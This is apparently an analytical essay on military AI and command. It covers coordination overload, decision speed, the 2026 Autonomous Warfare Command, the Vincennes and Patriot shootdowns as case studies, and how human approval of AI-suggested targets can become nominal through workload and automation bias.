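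Johnson thinks enthusiasts for speed have neglected the "orient" step of Boyd's cycle, which draws on people's experience and culture as well as new information. He also thinks software trained on past data will struggle when an opponent changes the rules. Even if he is right, software could still automate much of the coordination problem, such as matching twelve weapons to eight targets, because that doesn't require understanding what the enemy wants.

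A bigger difficulty is that people may have little left to judge. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen full of structures, and aircraft with only minutes of fuel left. An AI highlights one building, and the choice narrows to that building. Johnson cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's related point that software has power over people when it controls what they see without disclosing what it left out.

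Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, accepts much of the critics' distinction. He contrasts puzzles, such as identifying a vehicle, with mysteries, such as predicting the enemy's intentions, which have no answer that anyone can check in advance. He expects machines to handle most puzzles while soldiers interpret and challenge the output. But he also reports John Zerilli and colleagues' argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention and their skills decay.

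Human judgment could therefore become more valuable even if militaries don't provide more of it. Goldfarb and Lindsay are persuasive about what good command requires, but a military under time pressure may accept command that doesn't meet those requirements.

### Faster decisions may not mean a faster war

Goldfarb and Lindsay also question the common assumption that replacing soldiers with AI will speed up combat. They think wars fought with AI could drag on, because opponents will avoid AI's strengths and attack the human judgment it depends on. Johnson reports that some critics of Boyd see little use for his cycle beyond tactical situations such as air combat, and certainly none in managing an insurgency or a nuclear crisis.

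Faster planning also doesn't speed up the physical parts of an operation. Suppose aircraft need 60 minutes to refuel and load weapons, then 90 minutes to reach a target. Software that cuts planning from 19 minutes to 1, roughly the difference reported from DASH 3, shortens the operation from 169 minutes to 151, or about 11%. If the crews can plan while the ground staff load the weapons, the software saves no time.

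Ammunition imposes another limit. A force with 400 long-range missiles that fires 40 a day will run out in ten days. If better software lets it fire 80 a day, it will run out in five. Firing faster is an advantage if 400 hits are enough to win, or if the targets would move before a slower force could hit them. If neither is true, the force only runs out sooner. Hunter and Bowen discussed a similar point on the podcast Angry Planet, that a force can kill more without winning more.

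Recent experience gives this objection only mixed support. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that a US Army corps used 20 people and the Maven Smart System, a decision-support program, to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. They cite media reports that the same program played a key part in enabling the fast, sustained targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. During that campaign, Admiral Brad Cooper said AI tools could cut processes that had taken hours, and sometimes days, to seconds.

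These accounts suggest that preparing targets had been a serious bottleneck. But a hundredfold saving in staff does not mean a campaign moves a hundred times as fast, and Cooper was describing particular processes, not the war as a whole.

Missile and drone defence is an exception to the argument about pace. A missile flying at 300 metres per second and first seen 30 kilometres away leaves a ship 100 seconds to identify it, choose a weapon and hit it. Slower threats can be just as demanding in large numbers. Forty drones flying at 50 metres per second and first seen 10 kilometres away leave 200 seconds, or five seconds per drone if one person handles them in turn. The defender's weapons are already in place, so deciding ten seconds sooner may determine whether an interceptor arrives in time.

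Breaking Defense (2019) reported that US Air Force general Kumashiro had asked what it would mean "to articulate mission command in that environment", with so many threats to comprehend. A subordinate told to defend the ship still has no more than five seconds per drone.

Attackers sometimes face short deadlines as well. If a mobile launcher stops for only ten minutes, a staff that needs 19 minutes to decide will miss it. A staff that needs one minute can hit it if a weapon can get there in the remaining nine. The case for fast decisions is therefore strongest when the opportunity is brief and weapons are close to their targets, and it does not extend to every decision in the same war.

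### Somebody chose the overload

Critics argue that a state makes a policy decision when it buys a force too complicated for people to coordinate. It could have bought fewer platforms, hired more planners, or fixed which sensors work with which launchers. The officers in charge of the sixty craft may have no alternative to automation, but the government had these other options when it ordered the craft.

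Lindsay (2023) broadens this objection by arguing that military AI works best in well-organised institutions with settled procedures, so militaries that adopt it are likely to add more procedures to support it. This could unintentionally make administration too complex for anyone to manage. If so, automation will cause some of the complexity that seems to require it.

In a 2025 memo, for example, Hegseth ordered the US Army to merge headquarters, employ fewer generals and build cheap drone swarms that could overwhelm an enemy, according to Military Times' *SecDef wields axe to brass, HQs, formations to fashion leaner Army* (2025). The Army Secretary then announced plans to cut 1,000 headquarters staff positions. Fox News' *Hegseth orders sweeping Army overhaul and consolidation aimed at countering China* adds that the memo also called for AI-driven command and control at theatre, corps and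 division headquarters by 2027.

Within a few days, Army leaders set out to acquire more machines, employ fewer staff and buy software to help direct the force. If those headquarters later cannot manage without the software, that will be partly because of these choices. The case is imperfect evidence because the 1,000 positions may not have belonged to people who would have coordinated drones. Coordination was also one of the memo's aims, as Hegseth wanted the merged headquarters to synchronise missiles, electronic attacks, space systems and uncrewed vehicles.

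The best reply is that governments choose under pressure from rivals. If one side can afford thousands of drones and the software to direct them, the other may believe it must match them or lose. Johnson notes that several scholars expect the perceived advantage of moving first to create self-fulfilling spirals. Each government would then be formally free to refuse automation, but none would think it safe to do so.

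That reply shifts the argument from the number of combinations to politics. A commander with sixty craft wants help because of the number of combinations, but has that many craft because the government fears a rival. More staff or simpler designs could relieve the commander, but they would not reduce the government's fear of falling behind. An agreement with the rival might reduce that fear.

### The case for the Autonomous Warfare Command

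On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star headquarters. If difficulty coordinating large numbers of drones were driving the reform, his stated reasons ought to include it.

Hegseth's main theme was adaptation, according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. He said that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, and promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale". He also said that the pace of war was changing faster than "the process to support it". According to Military Times, he meant the process for buying equipment, although the remark resembles the overload argument. He wanted large numbers of cheap autonomous systems alongside a smaller number of sophisticated weapons.

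Project Agincourt, the team preparing the new command, gave similar reasons. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes a 19 October letter in which the team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, said the goal was "a system built to adapt at scale". They wanted regional commanders to choose their own mix of systems, and promised that performance in competitions, exercises and combat would determine which ones to buy in quantity. In a message to industry quoted in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, they also said the United States could gain an advantage by adapting "faster than adversaries".

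By early December the command had an approved mission but no permanent commander. Vincent obtained a memo dated 30 November in which West and Strasiser described the mission as building and sustaining large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems while "winning the cost exchange". (A defender who destroys a $20,000 drone with a $1 million missile loses that exchange.) The memo gave the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to send the president its choice of commander, and set 1 October 2027 as the target for an initial capability.

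The command's legal basis was less clear. Vincent reported that it needed authorisation from Congress. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president could create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although its special powers over budgets and purchasing might need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar command with more limited purchasing powers. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress did not act, the defense secretary could delegate the powers he already had.

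So the public case for the command includes cheap mass, faster acquisition and rivalry, but not the difficulty of pairing and timing drones in battle. The mission statement mentions "integrating the Joint Force and industry", but that means getting organisations to work together. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, comes closer to the overload argument when he says the command could improve how autonomous vehicles collaborate and how software handles the data they collect. But he presents these as opportunities, and his summary of the founding memo, which covers budgets, purchasing, careers and faster learning, does not include them.

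This silence is only modest evidence against overload as a motive, because an organisation set up to change how the military buys drones will naturally talk about buying them. Programmes for command software offer better evidence, and their stated reasons come closer to overload. Pfaff says the Army's Next Generation Command and Control system is meant to connect separate systems and analyse their data quickly, to gain a decision advantage over the enemy. Johnson says the Pentagon's plan for joint command software aimed for a faster decision cycle than an adversary's. Both programmes respond to the volume of information and the need for speed, which can overload a staff even if it has few platforms to combine.

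The command's emphasis on cost does not rule out coordination overload later. A military may buy drones because they are cheap, then automate their control because it has bought so many. Coordination would then be absent from the purchasing documents, and the problem would appear only when units tried to use the drones together. Critics who cite the documents explain well why militaries buy drones, but they still have to explain what will happen when thousands of them arrive.

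### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different patterns of automation. Jamming and crew shortages are the most useful alternatives to test because researchers could record both for individual units.

| Evidence | If coordination overload is the main cause | If jamming or scarce crews are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Where automation spreads first | Large, varied forces, even with good links and full staffs | Units with jammed links or too few people, even if they have only one or two platforms |
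| What software takes over first | Pairings, timings and reassignments | Navigation, steering and the final approach to a target |
| What happens if links improve | The need remains, and may grow as more platforms come within reach | Jamming becomes a weaker reason to automate, but a crew shortage remains |
| What happens if each sensor always works with the same launcher | The need falls, even with the same number of platforms | The need hardly changes |

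The last comparison would be especially informative. Researchers could give two similar staffs the same sixty craft, letting one combine them freely and requiring the other to use fixed pairs. If the first staff handed far more decisions to software, the number of possible combinations would be the likely reason. Both staffs would have the same links and number of people, so jamming and staff numbers could not explain the difference.

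Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable offer a possible field test, because jamming cannot cut the link to the operator. If units that switch to cables lose interest in autonomous flight, jamming was probably their main reason for wanting it. But cables limit a drone's range and can tangle, so researchers would have to compare missions over similar distances.

Existing examples give mixed evidence that coordination overload drives automation. US Southern Command has set up its own Autonomous Warfare Command to counter cartels and respond to major disasters, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command*. Those missions give little reason to think that having too many battlefield pairings to manage prompted the change. The Maven example looks more like overload, because the software took over work that once required 2,000 people, but much of that work involved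 finding and preparing targets, not assigning platforms to them. In the OFFSET trials, where one commander directed a large swarm, the workload rose most sharply when the network failed or vehicles blocked each other.

A proper comparison would require records from many units showing how many platforms each unit had, how freely it could combine them, how often its links failed and how many operators it had available. The records would also need to show when each unit adopted automation and which decisions the software took over, because software that flies a drone home after it loses contact has not taken over the commander's choice of targets.

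## What did the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns show about overloaded operators?

Until militaries publish records like that, some of the best evidence on how crews decide with too little time comes from accident inquiries. Advocates of automation cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew misread largely accurate data. Critics cite the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly jets in 2003 after software had classified them as missiles. Both cases show people failing under time pressure, but neither crew was coordinating many platforms.

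### The fight around USS Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

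Captain Will Rogers had a lot to follow. He was directing two other warships, one of his helicopters had come under fire, and an Iranian patrol plane was flying about 60 miles away. When his forward gun jammed, he turned the Vincennes hard at 30 knots so that the rear gun could fire. Equipment fell and lights flickered in the combat information centre, the room where the crew tracked the battle.

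The crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit another American warship, USS Stark.

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 9.47 a.m., 27 minutes late, on a course that would take it almost over the ship.

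| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | On board Vincennes |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 9.47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 9.50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military signal, and the crew label the aircraft an F-14 |
| 9.51 | 29 | 7,000 | An officer tells headquarters the ship will fire at 20 miles |
| 9.52 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| 9.53 | 16 | 11,230 | Warnings by radio continue, without an answer |
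| 9.54 | 12 | 12,370 | A petty officer reports that the aircraft is descending |

Rogers turned the firing key at 9:54:05. The airliner had been climbing since takeoff and was at 13,500 feet when two missiles hit it, killing all 290 people on board.

Just over seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire, but Rogers had known of a possible threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

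### How an airliner became a diving fighter

The mistaken label came from the ship's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and reads the code that comes back. Flight 655 sent a civilian code throughout. An operator selected the plane on his console as it took off, but he kept querying the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds as the plane flew away. During that time he picked up a single military code, which Fogarty thought could have come from an aircraft on the ground. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day could have carried the signal to the ship.

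The operator announced a possible F-14, and others on the internal circuit treated the identification as certain. One officer stood up and suggested the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The crew also had a timetable of civilian flights, but Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, says the sailor who checked it did not find the flight. Cox, who directed the Navy's history office, blames the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

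The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Most of them came from a petty officer whose console showed the aircraft climbing. Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help, and they suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already believe. The petty officer was sure that an F-14 was attacking, and attacking aircraft often dive.

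Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that someone had confused range with altitude. If the petty officer called out "fourteen, thirteen, twelve" for the distance in miles, a listener could have mistaken the numbers for altitude in thousands of feet. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate this mix-up would produce. But the petty officer testified that he had reported a falling altitude, so a listener's mistake cannot be the whole explanation.

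Cox blames a reused track number. Vincennes had first labelled the airliner 4474, but the frigate USS Sides had labelled it 4131, and the computers that linked the ships kept 4131. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The report was true, but by then 4474 was an American jet more than 100 miles away.

Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of this kind had occurred, because 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. That does not rule out Cox's version, in which someone asked about the old number. Fogarty's timeline shows that an operator on Vincennes opened the record for 4474 for five seconds at 9.52, when that jet was flying at 448 knots. After the shootdown, the ship reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although it had been flying at about 385. The similarity between the reported speed and the jet's speed may support Cox's version,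 but the timeline does not include the exchange he describes.

The crew's memories can't settle the matter. One supervisor recalled seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet, but the ship's data showed that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreckage was falling.

### Did the false reports decide the outcome?

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they were decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. He criticised the officer who advised Rogers on air threats for passing it on without checking his own console, which would immediately have shown the aircraft climbing.

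Checking the altitude would have taken seconds, so lack of time only partly explains the error. Rogers had set his display to follow the gunboats, and the ship's large shared screens could not show altitude. He relied on his adviser, who relied on the petty officer. The crew had divided the work sensibly enough, but nobody was checking the altitude report, which was the most important one.

Even simple tasks became difficult. The officer in charge of the ship's air defences repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons while trying to authorise an attack, and another operator sent him the same request more than 20 times.

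Advocates of automation can find the most support in Fogarty's opinion that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system. But Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The data showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, and someone still had to decide what that meant. Fogarty warned that a hostile aircraft could use such a code as a disguise.

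Software might easily have done worse. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 11 miles away. A program that followed his announcement exactly would have fired about a minute and a half earlier. But a program with a rule against shooting at climbing aircraft that used civilian codes would not have fired on the airliner.

### A fight the captain could have avoided

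Fogarty and Crowe treated the gun battle as something Iran had forced on the crew. David Carlson, who commanded USS Sides, disputed this in an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute. According to this account, Vincennes crossed into Iranian waters at about 9.40 and got permission to fire a minute later, but the gunboats did not turn toward it until 9.42. Cox adds that the admiral who gave permission did not know the ship was in Iranian waters, and that the first public version of the investigation omitted this.

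If Carlson is right, Rogers brought some of the overload on himself, because he could have stayed out of the gun battle and had more attention for the aircraft.

A data link gave Carlson, on Sides, almost the same information that Rogers had, but Carlson judged that the aircraft was not a threat. He noted that it was climbing fairly slowly and sending out no radar signals, and that Iranian F-14s had never attacked ships. He was not in a gun battle, which suggests that distraction and stress mattered on Vincennes. But the aircraft was not heading for Sides either, so Carlson had less reason to fear it.

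David Carlson, who commanded the nearby USS Sides, had correctly judged that the aircraft was not a threat. But when he heard that Rogers, the captain of Vincennes, meant to fire, he didn't object, because he wondered whether the crew of the more advanced ship knew something he did not. His own crew recognised the civilian code at almost the moment that Vincennes fired.

### What the Navy changed

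Fogarty recommended research into stress on modern warships, and Crowe wanted displays that would separate crucial information from the rest. In 1990, the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS).

TADMUS researchers developed training that taught teams to pass on information before being asked and to review their mistakes after each exercise. They also built an experimental display that showed how an aircraft's height and speed had changed and listed the evidence for and against treating it as a threat. On Vincennes, such a display would have shown the steady climb and the civilian code next to the F-14 label.

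These were attempts to help people make better decisions under pressure. The researchers did not propose taking the firing decision from the captain.

### How Patriot mistook a Tornado for a missile

Patriot protects troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

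Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, by comparing the aircraft's flight path and other characteristics with a set of criteria. Programmers had written the criteria to cover the many such missiles found around the world, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado happened to meet them as it came in to land.

A reply to the system's encrypted IFF query would have prevented the mistake, but the Tornado sent none. The board thought the most likely reason was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The crew had no reason to use the procedures for flying home without IFF.

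The Patriot battery could also have queried the aircraft with a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes for that day's flights. The board counted the missing codes as a contributing cause. Loading them might not have made a difference, though, because a complete power failure would presumably have stopped the Tornado from answering that query too.

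The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The Register (2004) quoted a description of the US troops as inexperienced, but the board said they were fully trained. The board criticised the training for covering generic threats and not how to recognise false alarms.

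The board also listed "autonomous" operation as a cause, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft in the area. The crew launched the missile themselves, rather than the software firing it automatically, and they followed the rules for self-defence.

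The British minister who announced the findings told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). A cockpit warning, narrower criteria or a better link to headquarters might each have saved the aircraft. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure.

### The F/A-18 and the F-16

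On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot classified one of the two lost aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was the one classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile.

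John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, has said that the battery that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode and fired without a separate order when the crew made its launchers ready. If so, operators had even less control over this launch than over the one that destroyed the Tornado. Hawley also criticizes the Army more broadly for automating much of the work without preparing operators to supervise what remained.

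In the third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a friendly Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Fox News reported that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft beforehand. This time the pilot made the final mistake, but both the pilot and the Patriot crew had equipment that identified the other as a possible enemy.

The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly" throughout the war. Training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

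### Too many friends and too few missiles

The panel said that Patriot worked largely automatically and that operators needed more control, which SpaceNews read as meaning that the system had too much autonomy. But the panel also said that this design would be necessary in a heavy missile attack, and it called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. At least eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

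Patriot's task was difficult because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days. Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, which is a very low rate per sortie. But if it engaged only the nine ballistic missiles and those two aircraft, 18% of its targets were friendly. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been only 0.2% of the targets.

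How much to automate depends partly on what is in the air. Trusting the software makes more sense when nearly everything approaching is a missile and people will die if the crew responds slowly. In Iraq, almost everything in the air was friendly, so the Patriot crews would have done better to doubt the software.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had the power to hold fire, so more control alone would not have been enough. They also needed independent information that could show them the software was wrong. The panel also recommended improving this information, because radars and headquarters were sharing data much less effectively than people assumed.

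### Opposite lessons, similar failures

The two cases differ less than their usual summaries suggest:

| | Vincennes | Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wrong label | An operator linked a stray military code to the airliner | Software applied criteria that people had made too broad |
| Evidence against the label | A steady climb and a civilian code, on the ship's own consoles | Friendly flight information that the battery could not see |
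| Time to decide | Less than four minutes | About one minute |
| Who fired | The captain | The Patriot crew |

In both cases, people accepted a wrong label and did not check it properly. On Vincennes, the equipment contributed to the human errors because the IFF query did not follow the aircraft and the shared screens did not show altitude. In Kuwait, people had chosen the software's criteria and trained the crews to trust it. Anyone who uses either case to argue for or against automation has to say which task the software should have done differently.

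Neither case provides much evidence about coordination overload, because matching weapons to targets was easy. Vincennes had missiles ready and one suspicious aircraft approaching, and the Patriot battery had one track to judge. A perfect solver for the weapon-target assignment problem would have assigned a missile to the airliner, as Rogers did, because someone had already labelled it a target.

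The Vincennes shootdown supports the case for automation somewhat better than the Patriot shootdowns do. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* describes one team in the command centre fighting the boats while another dealt with the aircraft, but both teams depended on Captain Rogers. If software had managed the gun battle reliably, he might have had time to check the aircraft's altitude himself. That is a fair argument for automating routine control so that commanders have more time for decisions, although it rests on a single incident.

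Accident inquiries also concentrate on failures. Researchers can't know how often people catch a false label unless they count the times a crew nearly fired and then stopped. The Defense Science Board's public summary gives the number of friendly sorties but not the number of times Patriot crews correctly overruled the software. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted the software more than most did or whether most crews would have fired.

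## How does supervision turn into nominal approval?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to judge one target. A headquarters that uses software to find targets may have to judge hundreds in a day. Its officers can keep the right to refuse any target and still give only nominal approval, meaning approval by someone who lacks the time, information or freedom to decide otherwise. This can happen gradually, without anyone changing the rule that a human decides.

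### From single attacks to exceptions

In a hypothetical case, an officer supervises sixty small craft in a strait full of fishing boats and enemy speedboats. Software identifies suspicious boats and sends the officer requests to attack them. In this simplified model, the officer's job could change in four stages as the requests increase. A real force might skip a stage or use several at once.

At first the officer approves each attack separately, after looking at a picture of the boat, its route and what is nearby. Even then, the software selects which boats the officer sees. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during a 2019 US raid in Syria, the Pentagon's Maven software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected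 his claim.

Next, the officer approves boats in batches. The software might group ten of them as "fast attack craft, northern channel". The officer can check that this description makes sense and perhaps open one or two pictures, but knows little about the other boats. If one of them is a fishing boat, the officer will probably miss it.

The third stage is a veto within a time limit. Each attack goes ahead after 60 seconds unless the officer stops it, so the officer is now "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". A request that nobody reads now leads to an attack, which it didn't in the earlier stages. The log looks the same whether the officer agreed with the software or was busy with something else.

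Finally, the officer monitors only exceptions. The software attacks the boats it rates as clearly hostile and alerts the officer only to doubtful ones. This saves a lot of work, but the officer never sees cases where the software is confident but wrong. The Tornado met Patriot's criteria for a missile, so a system that reported only doubtful cases might not have shown it to the crew.

| Stage | If nobody reads a request | What the officer stops knowing |
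|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | No attack | Which boats the software left out |
| Approval of batches | No attack | What most of the individual boats look like |
| Veto within a time limit | The attack goes ahead | Whether anyone checked a particular boat |
| Monitoring of exceptions | Routine attacks go ahead | What the routine attacks are hitting |

### When requests arrive too fast

If 120 requests arrive in an hour and each needs 45 seconds, the work takes 90 minutes. One officer cannot finish it within the hour without spending less time on some requests.

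The officer could spend only 30 seconds on each request. A full check might take 45 seconds, with 15 to read the request, 15 to study the picture and 15 to look for civilian boats nearby. If the officer skips the search for boats, even an alert officer will miss a nearby ferry every time.

If the officer insists on spending 45 seconds on each request, the queue will grow by 40 requests an hour. After three hours it will hold 120, and a new request will have to wait 90 minutes. A boat travelling at 20 knots will go 30 nautical miles in that time.

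A 60-second veto prevents the queue by letting attacks go ahead even if the officer hasn't finished checking them. If requests arrive evenly, one every 30 seconds, and each check takes 45 seconds, the officer can finish two out of every three in time. The other 40 attacks each hour go ahead without a full check. Batches of ten reduce the work to 12 decisions an hour, or nine minutes at 45 seconds each, but leave only 4.5 seconds per boat.

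A second officer would also solve the problem, since two people have 120 minutes for 90 minutes of work. Approval therefore becomes nominal partly because of staffing decisions. But two officers are enough only until the software produces more requests than they can review. At 240 requests an hour, three officers would have no time to spare.

In a hypothetical case, software makes 500 recommendations and 2% of them, or 10, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes lets 2 through. If weaker checks reduce the catch rate to 20%, 8 get through.

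If neither reviewer rejects any sound recommendations, the careful one approves 492 and the careless one 498. Their approval rates are 98.4% and 99.6%, so a commander who looked only at those rates could hardly tell the reviewers apart. More recommendations also mean more missed mistakes. If the software makes 5,000 recommendations with the same error rate, the careful reviewer lets 20 mistakes through, more than the careless one did with 500.

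### Why people stop checking

Automation bias can lead a person to follow bad advice from a machine, which is an error of commission, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning, which is an error of omission. Errors of commission are the main danger when an officer approves attacks, and errors of omission are the main danger when an officer monitors exceptions.

Better software can make both more likely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more of these errors when software was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This may be because a reviewer who keeps finding mistakes has a reason to keep looking. With an error rate of 2% and 45 seconds per request, a reviewer comes across a mistake about every 38 minutes. At 0.2%, the average gap between mistakes is more than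 six hours, and a whole shift may pass without one.

People are also poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps and to report when it occasionally made a double step. Within half an hour they were missing more of these, even though they had nothing else to do. An officer waiting for exceptions has a similar task. An alarm makes it easier, but it won't sound for attacks that the software wrongly treats as routine.

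Loss of skill takes longer to show. Lisanne Bainbridge, another psychologist, pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the ordinary work and leave people to handle the unusual cases. But people learn to handle them partly by doing the ordinary work. An officer who has only ever approved the software's labels may not notice that a boat sits too low in the water for a speedboat, though a predecessor who had identified thousands of boats by hand might have.

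### Do people follow bad advice?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how advice affected the way 9,000 adults in nine countries identified planes as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, participants did ten more in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden plane. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly chosen to be right or wrong.

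Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

But these figures cover every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants averaged 2.65 out of 5 correct in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of who defers too much.

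Kahn and colleagues studied bad advice more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had been to university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Estimated chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer | 18.2% | 8.3% |

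The second row covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the plane to check the advice. The estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, so the cadets' greater skill at the task does not fully explain the difference. Kahn and colleagues think military training may help but did not test this. They report that the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Those figures are lower, apparently because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

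According to the paper, both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which the researchers call algorithm aversion. This number is probably misleading because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers' historical example of aversion is also doubtful. They write that Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, had correctly identified the airliner, but Aegis could not identify types of aircraft.

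Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Officers who rely on such a label could be misled if the tests did not cover the conditions they face.

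These results are mildly encouraging, since most cadets did not simply obey the machine. But they made ten decisions in a survey that took about 12 minutes, for a small amount of course credit, with no lives at stake and no commander waiting. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission. The results describe how people behave at an early stage, before approval becomes nominal, when they still look at every target and form their own opinion first. Players in the mosaic wargames, who saw the software's plans before forming their own, tended to accept them readily.

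### Why organisations encourage approval

The people waiting for an attack will notice if an officer delays it by spending two minutes on a request, but the officer may never learn that a target they approved was wrong. Officers also get little credit for correct refusals, because nobody can identify the people who would otherwise have died.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results of a decision, whether a human or a machine had made it. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat such mistakes faster. He added that militaries rarely ask for software features that would prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

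Output goals add to the pressure. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* describes an American goal of making "a thousand decisions" in an hour, each classifying an object as friend or foe. If a team of 20 divided the objects among themselves and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one. This goal rewards speed more than approval, since classifying an object as friendly also counts. A goal for the number of targets struck would be worse, because every refusal to approve a strike would lower the score.

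Some of the pressure comes from written procedures. Kahn and colleagues note that if a military tells its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation rather than an individual's bias. The Army's training for Patriot crews, which taught them to trust the system, is a fairly clear example.

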